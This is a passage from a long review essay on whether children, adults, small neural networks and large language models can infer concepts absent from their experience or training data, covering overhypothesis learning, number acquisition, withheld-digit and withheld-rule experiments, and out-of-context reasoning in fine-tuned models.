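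Sighted and blind participants explained their answers differently. One sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. The blind participant may also have heard someone call a fairy tale book colourful, so this experiment is weaker evidence of inference than the one with the imaginary island. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained only on text gave similar but not identical estimates, which shows at least that ordinary writing contains the information needed to make them.

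### Generalising from one example

Sighted people also guess about things they have never perceived, and their confidence varies widely. In 1983, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and three colleagues asked 46 students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. There they would find a blue bird called a shreeble, a brown-skinned and obese man from a tribe called the Barratos, and a rare element called floridium that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. The students estimated what percentage of all shreebles would be blue, what percentage of Barratos men would be obese, and so on. Some students heard about one example of each, and others about three or twenty.

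Most students generalised from a single piece of floridium. Their most common estimate was that 100 per cent of floridium would burn green and 100 per cent would conduct electricity, and they were almost as sure about the tribe's skin colour. They were less willing to generalise from twenty blue shreebles or twenty obese tribesmen. Larger samples clearly raised their estimates of obesity but made little difference to their estimates for floridium.

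The students' explanations show why. Thirty-one students justified their answer about the flame by saying that samples of an element are alike. Thirty-one said that body weight varies within a tribe, and they estimated on average that 53 per cent of Barratos men were obese. The five who thought that weight was uniform estimated 79 per cent. In effect, the students treated floridium as Norton treats bismuth, and body weight more as he treats the melting point of wax.

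Nobody can check these answers, because the island doesn't exist. The belief about floridium agrees with chemistry, but the belief that all members of a tribe have the same skin colour may owe more to unfamiliarity. George Quattrone and Edward Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers films of a student making simple choices, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. Viewers generalised more readily from that student to the rest of his university when they thought he attended the other university. People apparently assume that groups they don't know well are more uniform than their own. So people can be confident about an unfamiliar category because they have seen many similar ones, or because they have seen too little of it to notice how it varies.

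### Learning what bags are like

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how experience could produce beliefs like those about floridium. They start from Goodman's example of bags of marbles and treat an overhypothesis as a set of probabilities that the learner can update, one level above her beliefs about any particular bag.

A simple version has only black and white marbles. Let θ be the share of black marbles in a bag. Before drawing from a new bag, the learner gives each possible θ a probability density proportional to

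θ^(*a*−1) (1 − θ)^(*a*−1).

Statisticians call this a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior. If *a* is small, nearly all of the probability is close to θ = 0 and θ = 1, so she expects most bags to be almost entirely white or almost entirely black. If *a* is large, she expects every bag to be about half and half. Now she draws one black marble. The probability that the next one from the same bag is black is

∫ θ² *p*(θ) dθ ÷ ∫ θ *p*(θ) dθ = (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1),

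where *p*(θ) is the prior. This is 0.95 for *a* = 0.05, 0.67 for *a* = 1 and 0.50 for *a* = 50. With *a* = 1 every share is equally likely beforehand, and the answer agrees with the rule of succession. The same black marble is therefore nearly conclusive for one learner and worthless for another, depending on what they believe about bags.

She can learn *a* from other bags. Suppose she begins by treating those three values as equally likely. After drawing one black marble from her first bag, she gives the next a 71 per cent probability of being black, the average of the three predictions. Then she draws two marbles from each of ten other bags, and every pair matches. The probability that a pair matches is also (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1), so the probability of ten matching pairs is about 0.63 if *a* = 0.05, 0.017 if *a* = 1 and 0.001 if *a* = 50. She should now be about 97 per cent sure that *a*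 = 0.05. If she draws a single black marble from a new bag, she will expect the next to be black with a probability of about 95 per cent. She is more confident than she was after one marble from the first bag because she has learned from the other bags that marbles in the same bag usually match.

Kemp and colleagues' model considers every positive value for the uniformity of bags and learns separately how common each colour is across the whole stack. To test it on Nisbett's tribes, they gave it data on 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Each tribe had a single skin colour, and obesity rates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. After one brown-skinned, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that about 99 per cent of the tribe would be brown, but it needed many more examples before it predicted that most were obese. A model that couldn't learn about tribes in general gave 75 per cent for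 both. The first model's predictions fit the students' answers, but Kemp and colleagues chose the data on the 20 tribes themselves, and the students' actual experience was presumably much messier.

The model also has implications that teachers might find useful. Suppose a learner can see only 64 marbles. If they all come from two bags, she will know those bags well but little about bags in general. If she sees one marble from each of 64 bags, she can't learn whether marbles in the same bag tend to be alike, because she never sees two from the same bag. The best choice is two marbles from each of 32 bags. She may then know more about bags in general than about any one of them. This contradicts the common idea that learners must master particular cases before they can form abstract beliefs about them.

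Suppose a learner draws a green marble from a new bag, having never seen a green one. She will expect more green marbles if she believes that bags are uniform in colour, but will have no idea what to expect if she believes that every bag is either all black or all white. Kemp and colleagues' model can learn that bags are uniform in colour only because they allowed for more colours than appeared in its data, and assumed that it could classify a new colour as a colour. So it can handle a new value of a feature it already encodes, but it can't discover a new kind of feature. They also say that their theory fixes from the start every overhypothesis the learner could reach, which is compatible with Fodor's view that learning never gives anyone a new primitive concept.

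### Infants and toddlers

One well-known overhypothesis is the shape bias. By about age two, children who hear a name for a new object apply it more readily to things of the same shape than to things of the same colour or texture. Linda Smith and colleagues (2002) tested whether experience could produce this bias early. Over eight weeks, they taught 17-month-olds the names of four invented categories, such as "zup". Each category contained two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour.

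The experimenters then showed the children an object from a category they had never seen, along with three others, one matching it only in shape, one only in texture and one only in colour. The children chose the object with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment, compared with the third expected from guessing. Children of that age don't normally show the shape bias in this test. The trained children also learned more names for everyday objects during those weeks, so what they learned from eight objects apparently helped them with many others. Two examples per category is also the number that follows from Kemp and colleagues' marble example.

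The second experiment included children who received the same training without the names. The experimenter said things like "here is one, here is another" and put both objects in a wagon. These children extended what they had learned to new members of the trained categories, but not to a new category. Kemp and colleagues' model predicts that they would succeed with the new category if they knew which objects belonged together. They may not have known this, and may have taken each pair as two separate things that happened to look alike. Another explanation is that the shape bias is specifically a belief about names. On either explanation, the children needed help from adults who had already sorted the objects into kinds.

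Infants may not need names for simpler cases. Kathryn Dewar and Fei Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, showed nine-month-olds an experimenter taking objects out of several boxes. Within each box, the objects resembled each other in one respect, such as shape. The infants looked longer when two objects from a new box broke this pattern, and psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. This indirect evidence suggests that infants can form expectations about a new box from what they have seen in other boxes, at an age when they understand few words.

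Even an infant that young has inherited a brain that treats some features as more important than others, as Quine thought every learner must. Larissa Samuelson (2002) tried to teach some toddlers a shape bias and others a material bias, but only the first group learned the bias it was taught. The second group might have learned with more training. But an innate preference or earlier experience with solid objects could also have made shape easier to learn, and experimenters can't raise a child who lacks both. Kemp and colleagues themselves say that some overhypotheses must be innate. These experiments therefore don't show how much of a child's generalisation comes from regularities she has encountered and how much comes from those her ancestors encountered.

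### How far children generalise about number

Carey's account of counting offers a harder test, because she argues that "exactly seven" is a new primitive for a young child. Much of the evidence comes from a task that Karen Wynn developed around 1990, in which an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of toys. A child who can recite the numbers up to ten may hand over one toy when asked for one, but grab a handful when asked for three. Once she has learned what the first few number words mean, one by one, she usually becomes able to count out any number she can recite.

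If Carey is right, a child who has made this jump should know that the next number word means one more. Barbara Sarnecka and Carey (2008), in *How counting represents number*, tested this by telling children that a box held five toys, adding one, and asking whether it now held six or seven. Children who could count out any number did better than chance, but those who knew the meanings of only the first few number words did not.

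In *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?* (2012), Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested 84 children who had passed Wynn's test and found that many didn't know that adding one object leads to the next number word. Even children who could count past 30 were more likely to know this for small numbers like five than for numbers like 25. This looks more like learning one number at a time than like discovering a rule. In *To infinity and beyond* (2017), Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and Barner tested 100 children between the ages of four and seven. The children were about five and a half or six before they could apply the rule to all the numbers they could count to and say that every number has another after it. This was roughly two years after children usually learn to count out sets correctly.

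These results are evidence against the idea that children make the whole generalisation when they learn to count, but they may make it later. A six-year-old who says that there is always a bigger number has gone well beyond any set she has counted. By then she has had years of practice, and Cheung and colleagues suggest that the repeating pattern of number words may have helped her. In English, "one" to "nine" follow "twenty" in the same order as they follow "thirty", so the language contains a regularity that a child can extend.

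Adults who grew up without a list of number words give a rough idea of what people can learn about number from the rest of the world. In *Number without a language model*, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never had access to a spoken or signed language they could learn. These adults communicated with their own gestures and lived among people who counted. When they described sets of more than three things, they often held up approximately, but not exactly, the right number of fingers. They also made errors when matching one set of more than three things to another.

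Of these experiments, this one comes closest to withholding a concept from capable people in a regular world, and they did not reliably work it out. That is evidence against the strong claim as applied to one person's lifetime. But growing up without a language affects much more than counting, so the lack of number words may not be the only cause.

The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) asked Pirahã adults to lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread in front of them. They usually succeeded with up to ten spools, but made more mistakes when the experimenter hid the spools first. They evidently understood what it means for two sets to match exactly, and could check it by pairing the objects one by one. But they lacked a way, such as a counting list, to keep the number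 in mind once the objects were out of sight.

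## Small neural networks trained with one concept withheld

Nobody knows everything the Nicaraguan adults had experienced, so it's unclear which gap in their experience explains their mistakes with number. Researchers who train a small neural network from scratch choose every example it receives, so they know exactly what they withheld and can repeat the experiment with a single change. Nobody could search a large language model's training text for hints of a concept this thoroughly. But a small network trained on an invented task may behave differently from a large one that has learned from the real world.

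Well-known early experiments tested new combinations of familiar words. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Networks trained on "jump" only on its own almost always failed at "jump twice", even though their training included "twice" with other verbs. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small tasks in which the words' meanings kept changing. It learned to combine new words about as well as people did, but it still failed on commands that needed longer outputs than any in its training.

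### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) later studied a harder case in *Nothing from Something*. They asked whether a network that has learned arithmetic with the digits 1 to 9 can work out how zero behaves. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two to four single digits, as in 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of the 10,000 training problems had 0 as a term or the answer, while all the test problems did, such as 2 + 6 + 0 and 3 − 3.

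The symbol 0 appeared in training only as the last digit of answers like 10 and 20, never as the number zero. It made up 2.5 per cent of the symbols the networks learned to produce.

Zeng and colleagues used a small network with 800,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a larger one with 124 million, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2. They first trained some copies of the larger network to predict English text. To keep arithmetic out of that text, they removed documents containing symbols such as + and =, and converted numerals below a million into words. The text still contained number words, probably including "zero", and it certainly contained "nothing".

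None of the networks generalised to zero, whether or not they had first learned from text. With more training, they became better at problems without zero but not at problems with it. When Zeng and colleagues added 64 problems with zero to the training set, the network that had learned from text solved more than 60 per cent of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90 per cent. They estimate that learning from text first reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5 per cent, so a network without it would need about 125 examples to match the other network's results with 64. They don't know what the text contributed, but one possibility they raise is that the network transferred a concept like "nothing" to arithmetic.

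Zero was arguably a definable concept for these networks, in the sense used here, as it was for the shepherd who can subtract. One of the training problems was 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4, in which the first three terms add up to zero. But a network can learn to answer such problems without representing the running total, so the training did not require it to treat "nothing left" as a number.

The training also discouraged the answer 0. No correct answer in training had begun with 0, so a network that predicted its training data well would give 0 almost no probability as the start of an answer, like the Solomonoff learner whose arithmetic books never mention twelve. This may explain the failures on 3 − 3, but not those on 2 + 6 + 0, where the answer is 8.

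Zeng and colleagues also tested one-billion-parameter versions of two public language models, Llama 3.2 and Pythia. Both had seen arithmetic in their original training, so the researchers gave them new symbols for all the digits and signs and taught them arithmetic again without zero. These models failed too, although they must have read about zero many times. This makes the experiment harder to interpret, because a network can apparently fail the test even if it has met the concept, by not connecting the concept with an unfamiliar symbol.

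The detailed results are less clear-cut than the study's introduction, which describes zero as a special case and reports no such trouble with other digits. When the experimenters withheld each digit in turn, the networks did best with 4, 5 and 6 and worst with 0, 1 and 9. In arithmetic that uses only the digits 0 to 7, the hardest were 0, 1 and 7. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a network can estimate a missing digit from its neighbours, and that middle digits have more of them.

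The errors fit this suggestion. In the run analysed, when the correct answer was a withheld 5, every wrong answer was 4 or 6. When it was a withheld 0, 71 per cent of the wrong answers were −1 or 1, so the network had often found roughly where the missing number belonged but answered with a number next to it. It did much worse when 0 was one of the terms. About 91 per cent of those errors matched the result of treating 0 as 3, 4 or 5. For example, it might give 12 for 2 + 6 + 0.

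The experiment is good evidence that a regular domain and a capable enough network don't guarantee that the network will infer a concept it has never observed. It is weaker evidence about current systems, which are far larger and can work through a problem in steps before answering. Zeng and colleagues' networks had to answer immediately, and nobody tried to teach them to reason about what 3 − 3 might mean.

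### A rule with one entry missing

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), Andy Gray of the company Kortical reports a more positive result with a different kind of gap in the training data. Gray trained small transformers to predict how a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, changes over time. In the main experiment, a cell's next value depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. It is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise.

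Three cells can form eight patterns, so the rule has eight entries. Gray withheld one entry by ignoring the network's predictions wherever that entry's pattern occurred, so training never corrected them directly.

Copying from similar cases gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the missing pattern is 111, which has three 1s and should therefore produce 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (011, 101 and 110) each have two 1s and produce 0. The three that differ in two cells produce 1, and 000, which differs in all three, produces 0. Let every visible pattern vote for its own output, with a weight *w*₁, *w*₂ or *w*₃ depending on how many cells differ. The votes for the correct answer minus the votes for the wrong one come to

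3*w*₂ − 3*w*₁ − *w*₃.

This cannot be positive if closer patterns get at least as much weight as more distant ones. The same is true whichever entry is missing, because changing any one cell always changes the output. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods that predict from similar cases.

The network could still learn the missing output from its effects. It predicted four consecutive steps, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for 111 at the first step put wrong cells into the row, which caused errors at the second step in places where training did correct the network. Gray found that two steps provide enough information to determine the missing output, while one step provides none.

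In 8 of 80 runs, the network recovered the missing entry within 50 passes through the training data. Gray then allowed 220 passes for the entries that had failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Until a network predicted about 85 per cent of the visible cells correctly, it nearly always gave the wrong output for the missing entry, as it would if it were copying. For two of the eight entries, some networks generalised to a consistent rule other than the true one.

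Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that anyone who claims a network has learned a model of its world should check that this isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. Gray made such a check, to see whether the input already contained the correct output in a disguised form. The output was almost impossible to read from the network's internal state after the first layer but easy to read after the second, so the network seems to have computed it.

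Gray compared training signals on another rule, which the proof about copying doesn't cover, and withheld eight of its 32 patterns. When the network passed its predictions on as probabilities, all ten runs succeeded, averaging 96.7 per cent accuracy on the withheld patterns. Probabilities help because a small change in the prediction for a withheld pattern slightly changes the later errors, and the direction of that change determines how training adjusts the network. When the network rounded each prediction to 0 or 1 first, only one run in ten succeeded. When it predicted a single step, none did, and its accuracy of 63.1 per cent was about what it would have got by always giving the more common output.

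Gray hid an entry and the networks recovered it from its consequences, which is a small example of what the strong claim predicts. But when training on single steps hid the consequences too, the networks could not infer the entry. The missing entry was also only slightly novel, since the network had seen all the parts of the pattern and both possible outputs, and lacked one bit of information.

A second experiment tested whether networks could recognise a combination of operations withheld from training. Each network received numbers produced by two operations in a row and had to name the operations. It trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs and was tested on the remaining one. On the four withheld pairs that Gray analysed closely, accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 per cent. It dropped to between 6 and 33 per cent when the training answers named the operations without showing the working.

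### Consequences of what a network has seen

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, studied the effect of the training signal more systematically. They built worlds of 1,024 states connected by actions. Each world obeys a constraint. In one, for example, "left" always undoes "right". In another, going "forward" and then "right" leads to the same state as going "right" and then "forward". Suppose that, in this second world, forward leads from state 1 to state 0, right leads from 0 to 2, and right leads from 1 to 3. Then forward must lead from 3 to 2, even if the learner has never seen that move.

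The networks trained on 95 per cent of the transitions. The other 5 per cent followed logically from the constraint and the transitions in the training set. The networks were not given the constraint, so they had to infer it too.

Detkov and Thomson compared two ways of training on the same paths. In next-state training, the network receives every state along the path and predicts the next one. In compositional training, it receives only the starting state and the actions, so to predict where two actions lead, it has to infer what happens in between.

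With next-state training, the networks learned every transition they saw but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. This was true of several network designs and of all four main kinds of constraint. Even when Detkov and Thomson made the network 17 times larger and the world eight times larger, and trained for longer, accuracy stayed below 1 per cent. With compositional training on paths of just two actions, average accuracy was 96 per cent for three of the constraints: actions that undo each other, actions whose order doesn't matter, and pairs of actions equivalent to a third.

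The fourth constraint was that repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start. Neither kind of training worked for this constraint, even with paths long enough to contain the whole loop. The regularity was in the data and determined the withheld cases, but the networks never used it. Detkov and Thomson don't explain why.

In 64 per cent of its errors after next-state training, the network gave the state that a different action would have led to from the same place. It generalised as if the two actions were the same, although they led to different states almost everywhere in the transitions it had seen.

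Compositional training also had limits. Some withheld transitions follow directly from those in the training data, while others require the learner to infer other withheld transitions first. A network trained on two-action paths was right about 95 per cent of the time on the first group. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent with one intermediate inference, 15 per cent with two and 5 per cent with three. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy with one intermediate inference from 49 to 95 per cent. These limits matter for the strong claim because the missing concepts people worry about would probably take many steps to reach.

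Exceptions to a regularity also lowered accuracy. In an invented family tree where each parent has exactly one child, "parent" and "child" undo each other, and a network with compositional training was right 99 per cent of the time. When each parent had a 10 per cent chance of a second child, accuracy fell to 63 per cent. When most parents had two children, it was 3 per cent or less. Most regularities outside mathematics have exceptions, as the second family tree does.

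Detkov and Thomson found the same contrast with realistic images and with language models. They trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters on facts about renamed people. The models almost never filled in withheld facts after sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but they got about 73 per cent of withheld grandparents right after sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The 73 per cent overstates how much the models inferred, because "parent's parent" nearly states the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed phrases that came this close to the answer from one of their invented worlds, accuracy fell from 92 to 50 per cent, still far above chance.

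### A colour outside the range

Researchers can use image generators to test whether networks generalise to things with a new appearance. A diffusion model learns to make images by removing noise step by step. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained one on pictures of digits in four colours on four dark backgrounds, using 120 of the 160 possible combinations and withholding the other 40.

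They then showed the model one picture of a withheld combination and used what it had learned to find related typical images and blend them into varied new pictures of the same kind. The best version of the method scored 76 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how realistic and how varied the pictures are. Using the most similar combination from training instead scored about 6. On photographs of faces, where people differ in many more ways, the best version scored only 25.

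Wang and colleagues also tested the model on two backgrounds of a kind it had never seen. It reproduced a black background well. With a white background, the digit kept its colour, but the typical images had dark backgrounds and the new pictures broke up into speckles. They conclude that the method can handle new elements that lie between familiar ones but not beyond them.

This evidence is thin, since it consists of one example of each. Black also doesn't strictly lie between the trained colours, because a computer stores it as zero red, zero green and zero blue, and no mixture of brighter colours gives zero. It is safer to say that black was close to the training data and white was far from it. In both cases the model received a picture of the new background, so it didn't have to infer that such a background could exist, but it still failed with white.

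### When training rewards the right model

In the experiments on zero, Gray's rules, and Detkov and Thomson's worlds, the training data contained a regularity that determined the missing case. Networks reliably got that case right only when they needed it, or the rule behind it, to get their training examples right. Gray's networks made visible errors later if they had the missing entry wrong, and compositional training required networks to combine actions. In the zero experiments, no training problem depended on treating zero as a number, and the networks failed. The successes were either new cases of a familiar rule or new combinations, and no experiment produced a new primitive far from anything in the training data.

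Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, offer a theory that helps to explain this. They assume that a few hidden variables generate everything the network observes, just as the positions of objects determine what an image shows. As with green and grue, infinitely many other sets of variables would fit the observations equally well, so the learner needs a bias to choose among them.

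Zhang and colleagues study a bias towards functions of low degree, where the degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. This preference is much like the low order of physicists' Hamiltonians. They prove that a network with one task gains nothing from recovering the hidden variables, because solving the task directly is never more complex. When many tasks depend on the same variables, it can be simpler to recover them once and use them for every task.

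This advantage disappears if all possible tasks are equally common, because every choice of variables makes some tasks simpler and others more complex. Zhang and colleagues call this a No Free Lunch theorem for representations. But if simple tasks are even slightly more common, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest overall solution recovers the true variables, apart from their order and signs. This result supports step 2 of the argument, that doing well at many tasks rewards a learner for absorbing regularities. It depends on the learner favouring the same kind of simplicity that is common in the world's tasks.

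Gray's rule shows what can happen when they don't. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the three cells, with −1 standing for a 1 and +1 for a 0. The true rule is then *abc*, which has degree three. But the function

1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*) + (*ab* + *ac* + *bc*)

has degree two and matches all seven visible entries if the missing one is 111. For 111 it gives +7, where the correct value is −1. A learner that chose the lowest degree would therefore get the missing entry wrong, even though the true rule is much shorter to write.

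A network's design also affects how well it generalises. Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on part of a curve, such as a cubic, and the networks predicted the rest poorly. When the researchers replaced the usual response curves of half the neurons with straight lines and parabolas, which combine easily into such curves, the networks continued the curve much better. The same change helped a transformer predict how balls fly and collide at speeds and sizes it hadn't seen. In both cases the data stayed the same, and the change in the network's bias improved its predictions.

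Another theorem comes closer to the strong claim. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a method that trains a network to describe two views of the same thing, such as successive frames of a video, in similar ways. A further condition keeps the descriptions spread out in a bell curve, so the network can't give everything the same description. In the world they consider, each hidden variable *z* changes between views according to

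*z*′ = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is random noise. The variable itself has a correlation of ρ between the two views, and a distortion of it of degree *d* has a correlation of only ρ^*d*. If ρ is 0.9, this means 0.9 for the variable, 0.81 for a quadratic distortion and about 0.73 for a cubic one. The most similar descriptions are therefore undistorted, and the best possible network recovers the hidden variables exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues write that it "has no choice but to learn the full World Model".

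Their proof assumes that the hidden variables are independent and follow bell curves, and they show that the guarantee holds for no other distribution within the class of worlds they study. A bell curve gives some probability to every value, so the theorem doesn't cover data with a range of values removed, like the light backgrounds in Wang and colleagues' pictures. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) points out that the result also doesn't establish that the network learns how the world responds to actions.

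The theorem by Richens and colleagues on agents' models of their environment concerns actions, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that are less general or see only part of their environment. But both versions apply only to agents that already succeed at a range of goals. After next-state training, Detkov and Thomson's networks had learned every transition they saw but still weren't agents of that kind.

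## Language models that infer what no training example states

The small networks in the previous section mostly had to learn everything from one invented task. A large language model has already been trained on text about cities, arithmetic and chatbots before researchers fine-tune it, or train it further on a small set of examples. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses a conclusion that follows from its training examples but is not stated in any of them or in the prompt. This matters for the strong claim because a developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave enough clues for a model to infer it.

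### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless facts. They gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about how far, and in which direction, each coded city lay from named ones. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it down to two points, and a third decides between them. Identifying a coded city such as Paris therefore requires combining several examples. The researchers made the task harder by using only named cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, adding a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance, and rounding the result.

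They then asked the models which city each code stood for. The prompt contained no distances, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. On average, they named the right city 56 per cent of the time. They could also use what they had inferred to pick a typical food of the coded city from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries. They gave the right dish a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. None of the new training examples mentioned food, so that knowledge came from the models' original training.

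The models had help from an instruction in every example, which explained that the codes stood for real cities, so they didn't have to work out that the numbers described a place. The choice of famous cities also helped. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Istanbul appears in far more text than Ankara, and the resulting prior outweighed the evidence in the examples.

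Other tasks used the same design with different hidden facts. In one, the models saw single inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as *x* + 14, each named by six random letters. Afterwards they could correctly define most of the functions and work backwards from output to input, though no training example included either task. They even managed functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883, which are unlikely to appear often in ordinary text. They had more trouble with some functions that both multiply and add. They were also poor at combining two hidden functions, although the researchers had trained them to do this with other functions.

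Another task involved biased coins. Each training example reported one toss, and the models had to tell whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Distinguishing the two with 90 per cent accuracy takes at least 122 tosses. All the models favoured "80 per cent", but those trained on the 80 per cent coin favoured it more strongly. The strength of this preference correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. The models had therefore combined information from more than a hundred separate examples, but a user who asked them directly would often have got the wrong answer.

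In a puzzle about hidden values of 0 or 1, the training examples revealed only whether the sum of several values was odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent. It did much worse when the hidden fact had no name. In that task, each example showed three inputs and outputs of one of two functions, without naming the function. The models learned to predict these examples almost perfectly, but were poor at picking out the two functions from a list, though better than chance. This task is probably the closest to ordinary training text, where nothing marks which passages are clues to the same hidden fact.

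Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed with the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even puzzle. The comparison is uneven, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers didn't try to get the best results from prompting. But going from 10 examples to 200 made little difference. If GPT-3.5 couldn't solve the puzzle with the examples in its prompt, a fine-tuned copy probably worked out most of the answer during training, rather than by recalling memorised examples when asked.

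GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but Treutlein and colleagues thought in 2024 that their test problems were too simple, and the results too unreliable, for such reasoning to be a practical danger yet. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these success rates are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### From a description to the thing described

In the experiments above, the models inferred the underlying fact from many observations. A learner can also start with a general description and recognise a case that fits it. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Someone who sees a wet lawn may infer that it has rained, but if the day is dry and there is a sprinkler on the grass, the sprinkler is a better explanation.

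Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", always wrongly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described each chatbot in 300 questions and answers but included none of its replies. They then gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier answers seemed to follow one of these habits, and asked the model its name.

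GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time after seeing one or more German answers, compared with 49 per cent after seeing none. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing answers full of vowels. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

Imran and colleagues also trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers in which more and more words began with vowels. A model that was first given the descriptions began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model without them took all seven. The model given the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, but by the sixth it used the name less than before the training began. The descriptions evidently made the habit easier to learn, but it is less clear that the model inferred which chatbot it was imitating.

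An earlier account of these experiments, *Cross-context abduction*, offers a simpler explanation. Training on sentences that contain both "Pangolin" and "German" may bring the two words closer together inside the model, where "German" is already close to German words. German text would then make the name "Pangolin" more likely without any search for the best explanation. This would also explain why the one clear success involved a language, which has a familiar one-word name, unlike the habit of starting words with vowels.

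### Whether the model already had the concept

A similar doubt applies to the coded cities. A commenter on the forum post announcing Treutlein and colleagues' results argues that fine-tuning only connects a new name to something the model could already represent. For example, a hidden function *f* might subtract 176. GPT-4 gives sensible answers about *x* − 176, so something inside the model must already represent that function. At the start of fine-tuning, the name *f* activates this representation only slightly, along with many others. Each training step strengthens the connection that improves the model's predictions, until *f* reliably activates "*x* − 176". The model can then define or invert *f* because it could already do so for *x* − 176 before fine-tuning.

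If the commenter is right, the experiments tested whether models can select a concept, and provide little evidence about whether they can form one. Paris was certainly not a new concept for GPT-3.5. The most novel hidden facts were functions like *x* + 883, which are at best new combinations of familiar numbers and operations. But the commenter also concedes something to the weak claim, because he or she thinks it obvious that language models can handle concepts that appear nowhere in their training data, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate. On this view, a model can handle new combinations before anybody fine-tunes it.

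Another commenter accepts the explanation but finds it alarming, because once a model has learned one unstated pattern, further training could use it as part of another, until the model contained concepts far from anything in its data. Nobody in the discussion offers evidence that this happens. GPT-3.5 did poorly at combining two hidden functions, which is evidence against the idea for that model. Detkov and Thomson's finding that accuracy fell steeply with every extra step of inference also counts against it.

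One of the researchers replies that the models were much more reliable at predicting new training examples than at stating the regularity behind them. A later check supports this. Across models and functions, the accuracy of predictions outside the trained range correlated only weakly with the accuracy of definitions (about 0.16). One model predicted 1.75*x* well within the trained range, yet defined the function as 3.5*x* and 2*x*, among other things. If the function's name simply activated the concept "1.75*x*", the predictions and definitions should have succeeded or failed together, so the commenter's account is probably too simple for at least some of the functions.

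In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what fine-tuning had changed inside Gemma 3 12B, Google's open-weight model. In one task, they fine-tuned it to always choose the safer of two options, or always the riskier, without labelling the options as safe or risky. Afterwards the model could accurately describe itself as cautious or risk-taking, though no training example had described it either way.

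The researchers confined the fine-tuning to one layer of the network and measured what it added to the model's internal state at each word. It added nearly the same thing every time, even when the model was reading about the Battle of Trafalgar. They call this addition a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's output in one direction. The words that best matched the cautious model's vector included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The researchers then trained a steering vector from scratch, changing nothing else in the model. On questions about risk, hidden cities and hidden functions, it worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared.

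They suggest that the original model already has a representation of the concept and uses it for many tasks, so pushing the model towards it improves performance on all of them at once. The evidence for this is good for risk but weaker for cities and functions, where the vectors didn't match any meaningful words. The obvious way to make "City 12345" behave like London would be to add the difference between the model's internal states for the two names. The trained vectors for functions looked quite different from such differences, and separate training runs produced vectors with little in common. Many different vectors may push the model towards the same concept, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

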